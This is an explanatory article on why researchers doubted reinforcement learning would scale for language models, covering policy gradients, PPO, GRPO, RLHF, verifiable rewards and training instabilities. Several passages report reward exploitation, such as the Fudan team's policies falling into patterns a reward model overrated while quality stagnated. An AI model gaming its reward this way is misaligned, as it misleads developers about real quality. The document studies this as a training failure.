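# Technical reasons researchers doubted reinforcement learning would scale on language models

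## How is a language model trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts itself so that high rewards become more likely. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers have trained text-producing networks by reinforcement learning since about 2015, but until late 2024 many expected it to remain a small final step for models that had already learned almost everything from existing text. One reason was that the training was expensive and tended to break down. Researchers also expected rewards to be rare because there are so many possible texts, and they worried that a model might learn to collect rewards without doing the task well. In addition, the usual method treated a whole answer as one action, and a single reward per answer seemed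 too little to learn much from.

### From predicting text to choosing it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run existing text through the model and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. Developers often pretrain modern models on 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained many openly released models.

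Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, text about John McCain, and what looks like stray text from web pages. Supervised fine-tuning fixes much of this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-token training on those answers, so the model learns to imitate them. A person or another model must supply each answer, and the method does not identify bad answers for the model to avoid.

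In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns from the score, or reward, that each one receives. The field's vocabulary comes from robots and games, where an agent observes a state and takes an action, and its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final reward. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which simplifies the calculation below.

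### The policy gradient

Checking the model's final answer gives a score of 1 or 0, which can't be differentiated with respect to the network's parameters. Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the model's probability of producing that answer, which varies smoothly with the parameters.

The quantity to raise is the expected reward: for every possible answer, its probability times its reward, all added up. When the parameters shift a little, the rewards stay put and only the probabilities move. The gradient (the direction of steepest increase) is therefore a sum of changes in probability, each weighted by a reward. Nobody can add up all possible answers, but a change in probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. That substitution turns the sum into an average over answers drawn from the model, which a batch of rollouts can estimate. The result is REINFORCE,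 which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

gradient = average over rollouts of (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(tokenₜ | text before it)

Here R is the rollout's reward, π is the policy, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable. When b is zero and rewards are 1 or 0, the rule makes every token of a successful answer more probable, and failed answers have no effect.

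The number b, called the baseline, can greatly reduce the noise in the updates. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled answer, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one and the terms b adds therefore cancel out on average. Suppose a model chooses between answer A, with a reward of 11, and answer B, with a reward of 10, and currently picks each half the time. A single parameter controls the choice, and ∇ log π is +0.5 when the model samples A and −0.5 when it samples B. Without a baseline, the update is +5.5 after A and −5 after B. The average update, +0.25, makes A more likely, as it should, but each single update is at least twenty times that size, and the half that follow B make A less likely. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is +0.25 in both cases.

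In real models, which have billions of parameters, the noise never fully cancels. Lambert adds that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, because the returns are then scattered zeros and ones instead of closely clustered values. The difference R − b is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the rollout did than expected. Later algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how much they let one batch change the model.

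### PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE in its basic form takes one step on a batch of rollouts and then discards the batch. Generating rollouts costs time, so developers would like to take several steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that doing this with a plain policy gradient often caused destructively large changes to the policy. Their method, PPO, tracks a ratio: an action's probability under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. The ratio starts at 1. PPO then maximizes

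the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

where clipping confines the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε at, say, 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage that had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it. Once its probability passes 0.12, the objective goes flat and that token contributes no further push. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by a fifth. If an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the unclipped term applies and the correction goes through in full. The limit is a soft one, because updates driven by other tokens can still carry a probability past the edge.

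Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. Using neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39, worse than a random policy. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, which is tiny compared with language models.

PPO usually uses a second network, the value network, which predicts the rollout's final reward at each token, and this prediction serves as the baseline. In one of Lambert's illustrations, the final reward is 0.73 and the predictions climb from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, so the first token has an advantage of 0.28 and the last has none. The value network thus gives tokens in the same answer different amounts of credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, objected that the value network is typically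 about as large as the policy and so requires a lot of memory and computation. It also objected that the network must learn to predict accurately at every token, although the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

The alternative that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, GRPO, does without the value network. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline:

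advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a language model gives four answers when asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, and only one gives the correct total, 77. That answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared difference from the mean, which here is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433.

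| Final answer | What went wrong | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | nothing | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 78 | counted 1 as a prime | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 75 | left out 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 86 | counted 9 as a prime | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact numbers depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four before taking the square root gives +1.5 and −0.5.

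Every token in the first answer receives the same advantage of +1.73, and every token in the others receives −0.58. In the answer that left out 2, the model may have added the other seven primes correctly, but the update makes that addition less likely along with the omission. GRPO then applies the same clipping as PPO.

If all four answers were wrong, or all four right, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on questions that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. When correct answers are rare, each one has a large effect on training. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and if rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single correct answer among the 64 would have an advantage of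 about 7.9. A variant named Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, on the ground that doing so inflates the weight of questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert notes that this change also reduces the weight of hard questions on which a single attempt succeeds, which may be the ones worth learning from.

### Training on human feedback

Both algorithms need a reward, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most of what people ask a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a second model to predict human judgement, and uses its predictions as the reward. The standard method is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three steps.

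1. Supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a reward model to give the preferred answer of each pair the higher score. The difference between two scores stands for the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other, so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance and a lead of 2 points 88%.
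3. Reinforcement learning. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

The third step carries a risk. A reward model has learned from ordinary answers, and a policy under pressure to score well may drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. What the policy maximizes is then

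reward − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π₀ is the reference model, here the one from step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the trained policy gives a thousand times the reference model's probability costs 6.9β. With a large β the policy hardly moves. With a small one it has more room to improve and also more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. PPO implementations usually take the penalty off the reward token by token, whereas GRPO in its original form adds it to the objective as a separate term.

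### Rewards that a program can compute

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output, so the reward doesn't have to come from a prediction of human preferences. The program might compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 training prompts were half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. In Lambert's coding example, the model is rewarded only if its Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

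A reward model estimates a broad quality, often wrongly. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted which of two answers a labeler would prefer about 72% of the time for labelers whose judgements were in the training data, and about 70% of the time for other labelers. A verification function gives a definite result but checks something much narrower. It can confirm that the total is 77 without checking the reasoning, and a program that passes three tests may still fail on other inputs. When the *Tulu 3* team added reward-model scores to the verifiable reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model did worse than with the verifiable reward alone, and its average across other benchmarks became noisier.

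The KL penalty was still useful in those experiments, even with the check. As the team lowered β and the model moved further from its starting point, average benchmark scores typically fell. Many later developers removed the penalty anyway. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs, in which the model needs room to explore, and to rewards that are harder to exploit.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that even with a reliable check, developers still have to decide what else to reward, such as style or the length of the reasoning, and by how much. For open-ended tasks, they now also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. Another language model applies the criteria and combines the results into one score, so the training depends on how well that model judges.

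The choice of algorithm is independent of the choice of reward. *Tulu 3* used PPO with rewards from a program that checked the model's outputs. The first version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, used a reward model trained on labels derived from whether answers were correct.

Automatic checks allow a useful measurement as well. The metric pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Three of their example problems show where the gap comes from. A single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9 on the easiest, 0.17 on the next and 0.005 on the hardest. A hundred attempts make success all but certain on the first two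 and give a 39% chance on the hardest. To estimate pass@k without excessive noise, they drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of k samples would include at least one of these:

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The same arithmetic governs GRPO. On the hardest of the three problems, a group of four answers would contain a correct one about 2% of the time and a group of 64 about 27% of the time. In every other group the rewards are all zero.

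### Three periods, and what "scaling" means

From about 2015 to 2019, researchers applied policy gradients mainly to translation and summarization, often rewarding overlap with a human-written reference text. Some used human feedback as the reward. Ouyang and colleagues cite examples in translation from 2016 and 2018, and in summarization from 2019.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the dominant form of reinforcement learning for language models from 2019 to 2023. It began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and Lambert dates its first use on language models to a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. InstructGPT followed in early 2022 and ChatGPT in November of that year.

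Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025. Lambert counts o1 and R1 as the first models trained successfully on checkable answers, although the basic idea was old and several groups had tried it on a smaller scale.

Reinforcement learning scales if a model keeps improving as more computation goes into generating rollouts and updating the model on them. This computation is distinct from the size of the base model and from the time a finished model spends on a question. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a plot of this relation, which Lambert describes as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of reinforcement-learning compute adds roughly the same amount to the score. Under such a relation, each additional unit of computation adds less, but the score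 keeps rising. The Allen Institute's run for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, one of the few large runs that outsiders can inspect in full, lasted about 28 days on 224 processors, and its scores were still rising when the team had to end it.

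## Did deep reinforcement learning's cost and instability carry over to language models?

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by reward. Before anyone applied it to large language models, it needed huge amounts of practice in games and simulations, and the same program could succeed on one run and fail on the next. Both problems carried over to language models trained on human feedback. Developers have since removed several of the causes, mainly by discarding the extra networks that the PPO algorithm needed and by starting from more capable models. Longer runs on larger models then failed in new ways, which researchers were still working on in October 2026.

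### The record in games and simulated robots

Irpan, who was working on robotics at Google, collected the discouraging evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). One example was Rainbow, which DeepMind trained separately on 57 Atari games, scaling the scores so that human performance counted as 100%. Its median score passed 100% after about 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play, although most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. The previous record holder had needed 70 million frames, and the best-known earlier system had not reached human level after 200 million.

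Irpan found training unreliable even on one of the simplest test problems, in which a network learns to balance a pendulum upright and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum nears the vertical. Irpan ran a debugged program ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Three of the runs failed, and by the field's standards this still counted as success. A researcher whose run failed could not tell whether the cause was a bug, a bad setting or bad luck, so researchers had to repeat every experiment several times.

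In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, ten times with identical settings on a simulated running robot and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much (p = 0.0016) that they seemed to come from different algorithms. Irpan read this as a sign of what careful selection of runs can produce. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Results also varied between three public implementations of TRPO, which scored 1,939, 834 and 205 with the same settings on the same task.

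Henderson and colleagues also found that enlarging the policy network could make PPO perform much worse, a more discouraging result for scaling. On a simulated hopping robot, PPO scored 2,790 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers. When they enlarged the layers to 400 and 300 units and changed nothing else, it scored 61. Each update changed the larger policy about 34 times as much, as measured by KL divergence. They suggested that a larger network might need a different learning rate or clipping limit. PPO and TRPO were still the most stable of the four algorithms they compared.

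All these networks were tiny and started from random parameters. Irpan thought reinforcement learning might do better at fine-tuning a policy that had already learned from examples, as in the first version of the Go program AlphaGo.

### What went wrong on language models before 2024

RLHF followed that plan and was still difficult. While building InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value network. This instability arose during supervised training on human comparisons, before reinforcement learning began. They used a reward model and a value network with 6 billion parameters each for policies of every size. In preliminary tests, the smaller reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

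Using a smaller reward model and value network also saved memory. PPO with human feedback uses four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value network. For the largest InstructGPT model, these had 362 billion parameters in total. If all four had been as large as the policy, the total would have been 700 billion.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), from Fudan University and ByteDance, gave the need to coordinate four models as one reason why PPO was hard to scale. It described stable training as an unsolved puzzle and added that the cost of failed runs discouraged researchers from trying RLHF at all. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO appeared to work. The reward rose and the training loss settled, which are the two curves a developer would normally watch, but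 human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers correspondingly better. The policy had fallen into a few patterns that the reward model overrated, and its answers had become longer and more predictable.

The Fudan team then tested known fixes and combined the most useful into a version named PPO-max. It normalizes and clips the rewards, applies a KL penalty at every token, and trains the value network for a while before updating the policy. Training with PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. The team also compared ways to restrain the policy, and only penalties on KL divergence or entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens) kept training stable for long. Anthropic had earlier reported that a KL penalty had little effect, but it used a weight of 0.001, while the Fudan team used 0.05.

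A detail that few people would think to report could also change a training run. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to rebuild OpenAI's 2019 code in a newer software library. Both libraries provide Adam, a standard rule for turning gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients plus a small constant, which limits the step when gradients are small. In the newer library, that constant is effectively much smaller at the start of training. With the same prompts, answers and rewards, this difference alone made the policy change about six times as much early in training, measured by approximate KL divergence, and triggered PPO's clipping 4.4 times as often. Results on the smallest GPT-2 model were roughly the same either way, but on GPT-2 XL, the largest, the newer library's Adam made larger updates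 and the KL divergence spiked.

Hugging Face did not try to reproduce OpenAI's summarization experiments, because training was slow and brittle. One run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31 an hour, or nearly $3,000 in total, and the resulting model had overfitted. In March 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduced the summarization work across several model sizes, still using PPO with a learned reward model.

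### Why the training is fragile

Part of the trouble is noise, which is worse when rewards are sparse. Sun (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* that sparse rewards and the large number of possible actions made RLHF harder than the problems that related methods usually handled. Larger batches help because averaging over independent samples divides the noise by the square root of their number. The Fudan team updated its policy on 32 answers at a time. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512. The larger batch alone should cut the noise by a factor of about four.

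The value network adds its own errors, especially early in training, when its predictions are poor. Developers usually start it from the reward model, which has learned to score finished answers, but the value network must judge every partial answer too. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that training the value network in advance smoothed the first part of a run. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that reliable predictions become harder to get as answers grow longer and tasks more complex. Reasoning models produce very long answers, so the problem would have grown as reinforcement learning became more important.

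The third cause is that the policy generates its own training data. A bad update makes the policy produce worse answers, and the next update learns from those answers. Supervised training avoids this problem because its examples are fixed. Irpan theorized that a policy improves quickly if it happens to find good examples early, but collapses and learns nothing if it doesn't find them in time. PPO slows this feedback by limiting each update and using fresh data, which Sun regarded as its main advantage over methods that reuse older data.

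### What simpler methods and stronger models fixed

GRPO removed the value network, along with its memory use and its errors. Developers then found that they could do without two more of the networks. This comparison sets the largest InstructGPT run beside the system in *DAPO*:

| Network | InstructGPT (2022) | *DAPO* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
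| Reference model | 175 billion | none |
| Reward model | 6 billion | none; a program compares final answers |
| Value network | 6 billion | none |

A better starting model also mattered. Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried PPO-max on a model without supervised fine-tuning. Its command of language deteriorated severely, and they concluded that supervised fine-tuning was indispensable. Less than two years later, the *DAPO* team started from a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and raised its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, from near zero to 50%. This base model was larger and newer, and the reward came from an answer check instead of a reward model. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the reward, but it does show that reinforcement learning does not always require supervised fine-tuning first.

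The number of samples did not fall. InstructGPT's policies trained on 256,000 answers in total. The *DAPO* system generated 8,192 per round, 16 for each of 512 questions, and would have passed InstructGPT's total in its 32nd round. But samples became easier to obtain, because a model can generate text without a robot and a program can check a numerical answer without a person. Irpan had listed experience that is easy to generate in nearly unlimited amounts among the conditions under which deep reinforcement learning tends to work.

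### Entropy collapse

*DAPO* reports that in initial runs with PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell rapidly until the policy gave nearly identical answers to some questions every time, so GRPO could learn little from those questions. Checking answers for correctness did not prevent this problem, which resembles the repetitive patterns that the Fudan team saw in 2023.

*DAPO* traces entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs lose variety during training, partly to PPO's clipping rule. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before the objective stops pushing it up. A token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain while unlikely ones barely move, even when they led to a correct answer. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 but leaves the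 lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let training push unlikely tokens to zero. The effect of the higher limit compounds over rounds of training. A token that rises exactly to the limit in every round needs 16 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under the old limit.

Like many developers of reasoning models, the team had also dropped the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues (2023) noted that the penalty helps keep a policy from settling on one kind of answer too early, so without it, preventing this may have depended more on the clipping rule. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) later adopted the higher upper clipping limit for prolonged training and reported that it helped preserve entropy.

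### Collapse in very large models

Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, reported a more drastic failure, in which training very large models with GRPO often collapsed irreversibly. Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model did not rescue a run, even when they also retuned the clipping limits, allowed longer answers or changed the questions.

They blamed the ratio of new to old token probabilities that GRPO inherits from PPO. Such ratios are a standard way to correct for data from a slightly different source, but the correction works as an average over many samples. GRPO has one sample at each position, so each ratio mostly adds noise, and a long answer contains thousands of them. Their method, GSPO, computes a single ratio for the whole answer:

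ratio = (π(answer) / π_old(answer))^(1/length)

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It stays very close to 1, so the team set the clipping limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in its GRPO runs. Suppose one token in a successful 1,000-token answer doubles in probability and the others stay the same. The ratio rises to about 1.0007, which exceeds the limit, so the whole answer drops out of the update. Under GRPO, only that token would drop out. GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in the team's runs and still learned more from the same computation. The team took this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level signal was mostly noise.

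The failure was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer, so the token ratios compared the outputs of partly different networks. The team's first remedy, Routing Replay, recorded which experts the old policy had used and made the new policy use the same ones when computing the ratios. GRPO needed this to train properly, but it required extra memory and communication. GSPO trained properly without it because a change of experts affects the probability of a whole answer much less than that of a single token.

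### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Large training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they add numbers in different orders and round at different points. The policy-gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the policy it is updating, and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this mismatch violates that assumption. The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny rounding difference can make the router choose another expert.

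Small differences between the program that trains the model and the one that generates its answers add up over long answers. If the probabilities they give each token differ by a random, independent 1%, the probabilities they give a whole 10,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.7. Developers can correct for this by weighting the update by the ratio of the two probabilities. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these corrections. Weighting each token separately let training run longer but did not fully stabilize it. Weighting whole answers was more stable but slowed learning, because the ratios vary so much. Either correction added about 25% to the computation needed for training, and the finished model was still tuned for the training program instead of the one that would serve users.

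Qi and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of magnitudes but with little precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, while in FP16, an older 16-bit format, it is 1.00098. FP16 covers a narrower range, which makes pretraining harder, but by the time reinforcement learning starts, the model's values have settled into a known range. Qi and colleagues reported that switching to FP16, which takes a few lines of code, nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training faster and more stable with several algorithms and model families, including a mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI had already used FP16 weights for InstructGPT in 2022.

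Later papers dispute that rounding is the whole explanation. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch changes during a run and is closely tied to noise in the gradients, which a fixed rounding error would not explain. Lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly became longer, an early sign of instability, stabilized training and reduced the mismatch. The two accounts are compatible if rounding starts the mismatch and unstable updates enlarge it.

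Delay is another source of mismatch. To avoid idle processors, many systems keep generating answers with slightly outdated parameters while the trainer updates the model. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of delay from that of rounding and found that a correction that works for one can fail for the other. Their correction for delayed sampling prevented collapses that token-by-token weights had not. It also kept the policy close to one trained on fresh data, with a gap at most twice that between two independent runs on fresh data. They tested it on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether it works at the scale where the Qwen team saw its collapses.

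### Checkable rewards or engineering?

The Fudan team's policies had learned to produce text that a reward model overrated. A checkable reward removed this failure almost directly, because a program that compares final answers leaves much less to exploit. Using a checkable reward also made the reward model unnecessary and weakened the case for keeping a reference model.

It did not make training stable. The *DAPO* team's first GRPO run already had a checkable reward, a strong base model and no value network. It reached 30% on AIME 2024, when DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. The team then added its changes one after another:

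| Change | Problem it addressed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | sound reasoning lost reward for being too long | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | entropy collapse | 38% |
| Penalize excess length gradually | abrupt penalty at the limit | 41% |
| Weight all tokens equally | tokens in long answers counted for less | 42% |
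| Replace questions with all-right or all-wrong groups | no learning signal | 50% |

Every run used the same correctness check, and only the gradual length penalty altered the reward, so most of the 20-point gain came from the algorithm and the handling of data. The sizes of the individual gains are less certain because they may depend on the order in which the team made the changes. Each score averages 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the noise in measuring a trained model. It does not show how much results would vary between training runs, which Henderson and colleagues had warned about.

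Engineering also helped on tasks whose answers could not be checked, since PPO-max and the 2024 summarization work both made PPO usable with learned reward models. Neither shows that such a reward would stay reliable through the much longer runs of 2025, and the Fudan team saw rewards rise while quality stagnated, which suggests that it might not. Separating the effect of engineering from that of checkable rewards would require training for equally long against a learned reward model, with the newer fixes in place. On the present evidence, engineering was the main reason large runs stayed stable. Checkable rewards gave developers a reason to continue those runs, because a higher score usually meant more correct answers.

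## Could trial and error find good text among so many possible sentences?

Random search could not find good text among so many possible sentences. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from texts it produces, so its success depends on how often the pretrained model produces a good one. In 2019, researchers who studied translation models concluded that reinforcement learning could do little more than promote words the model already ranked near the top. Stronger base models have since made trial and error practical on many tasks, because they succeed once every few attempts or every few dozen. Where a model almost never succeeds, it still has too few good texts to learn from, so developers in 2026 train it on easier problems and give it partial solutions.

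### The size of the search

GPT-2 and GPT-3 choose each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a 20-token answer can take 50,000^20 forms, or about 10^94. Even if 10^24 of these were good, random search would need around 10^70 attempts to find one. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* that the huge number of choices was a core cause of unstable training.

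*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument most carefully. Most research on reinforcement learning had dealt with video games, which offer few moves, or simulated robots, which have few joints to control. A translation model has tens of thousands of choices at each step, and almost every sentence it could write is wrong. Starting from a pretrained model makes rewards less rare, but that model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Policy gradients learn only from what the model samples, and it rarely samples any other tokens.

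Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, tested reinforcement learning without pretraining. Their model was given a photograph and an answer, and had to write a question about the photograph that had this answer. A separate question-answering model then ranked possible answers to the question, and the reward was larger the higher it ranked the intended one. With a vocabulary of 14,810 words, a model trained with PPO from random parameters wrote questions that led to the intended answer 1% of the time, and one of its questions was the word "Amazing" repeated.

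They then used GPT-2 to rule out unlikely words. At each step, the model could choose only words to which GPT-2 gave a probability above 0.75%, so it never had more than 133 options. The success rate rose to 34%, compared with 41% for a model that had first imitated human-written questions and then trained with PPO. Without this filter, a KL penalty for diverging from GPT-2 left the rate at 1%. The model could therefore learn the task by trial and error once GPT-2 had filtered out most of the bad choices.

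### A simulation with 30,715 tokens

Choshen and colleagues asked how much reinforcement learning could add to a pretrained model. They simulated a single step of translation with one layer that assigned a probability to each of 30,715 tokens, and took the starting probabilities from a real translation model. The target token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens with the highest starting probabilities received 1, and the rest received 0. They trained the layer with REINFORCE at a learning rate of 0.1, roughly a thousand times what translation researchers normally used, because smaller rates brought no improvement.

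Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most probable token only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, the estimated length of a real training run. Training would therefore leave many errors uncorrected, because when the real translation model did not rank the right token first, it ranked that token fourth or lower about half the time.

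They also ran a control in which every token earned a reward of 1, so the reward contained no information. A single update still made the distribution more concentrated, or "peakier", and lowered its average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. To see why, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each token has an adjustable score that determines its probability. Sampling the likely token raises its score by 0.1 units, and sampling the unlikely one lowers the likely token's score by 0.9 units. These changes cancel on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. But nine updates in ten raise the likely token's score, and each of these makes the model more likely to sample it again.

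Choshen and colleagues then trained a complete German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The system's score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, it rose almost as much, to 30.72. They suspected that much of the gain came from the peakier distribution rather than the reward. Researchers raised a similar suspicion in 2025, when some models improved under random rewards.

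They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only a model that was already "nearly" correct. Re-ranking the model's own best candidates might achieve the same gain more easily. In related work in 2024, Havrilla and colleagues observed that the attempts models made at mathematics problems during training hardly went beyond the kinds of solution they had already learned from examples.

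The simulation was easier than real training in that its rewards had no noise, but it was harder in other ways. The rewards were never negative, so each of the ten initially likely tokens gained probability whenever the model sampled it. With a baseline near 1, sampling those tokens would have barely changed their probabilities, and Choshen and colleagues noted that their simulations converged faster when they centred the rewards around zero. The simulation also treated each context separately, whereas in a full network an update for one sentence changes the probabilities in many others.

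### When the reward contains new information

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that the model in the earlier study had little left to learn, because its reinforcement learning used the same kind of text as its pretraining. They pretrained one German-to-English model on transcripts of talks, then trained it further on the same transcripts with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they pretrained another on WMT15, a general collection of translated text, and used reinforcement learning to adapt it to the talks.

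In the first situation, the best method gained only about half a BLEU point. The second produced much larger differences:

| Training after pretraining on WMT15 | BLEU on talks |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Same reward for every translation | 20.35 |
| Plain policy gradient | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
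| Supervised fine-tuning on human translations | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training compares several translations of the same sentence, much as GRPO later compared several answers to one question. It gained 6.7 points, compared with 4.5 for the best policy-gradient setting. A constant reward gained nothing at the same settings and 0.09 points with a lower learning rate. The reward clearly mattered when it gave the model new information. Much of the improvement came from allowing negative rewards, which let the model move away from poor translations as well as towards good ones.

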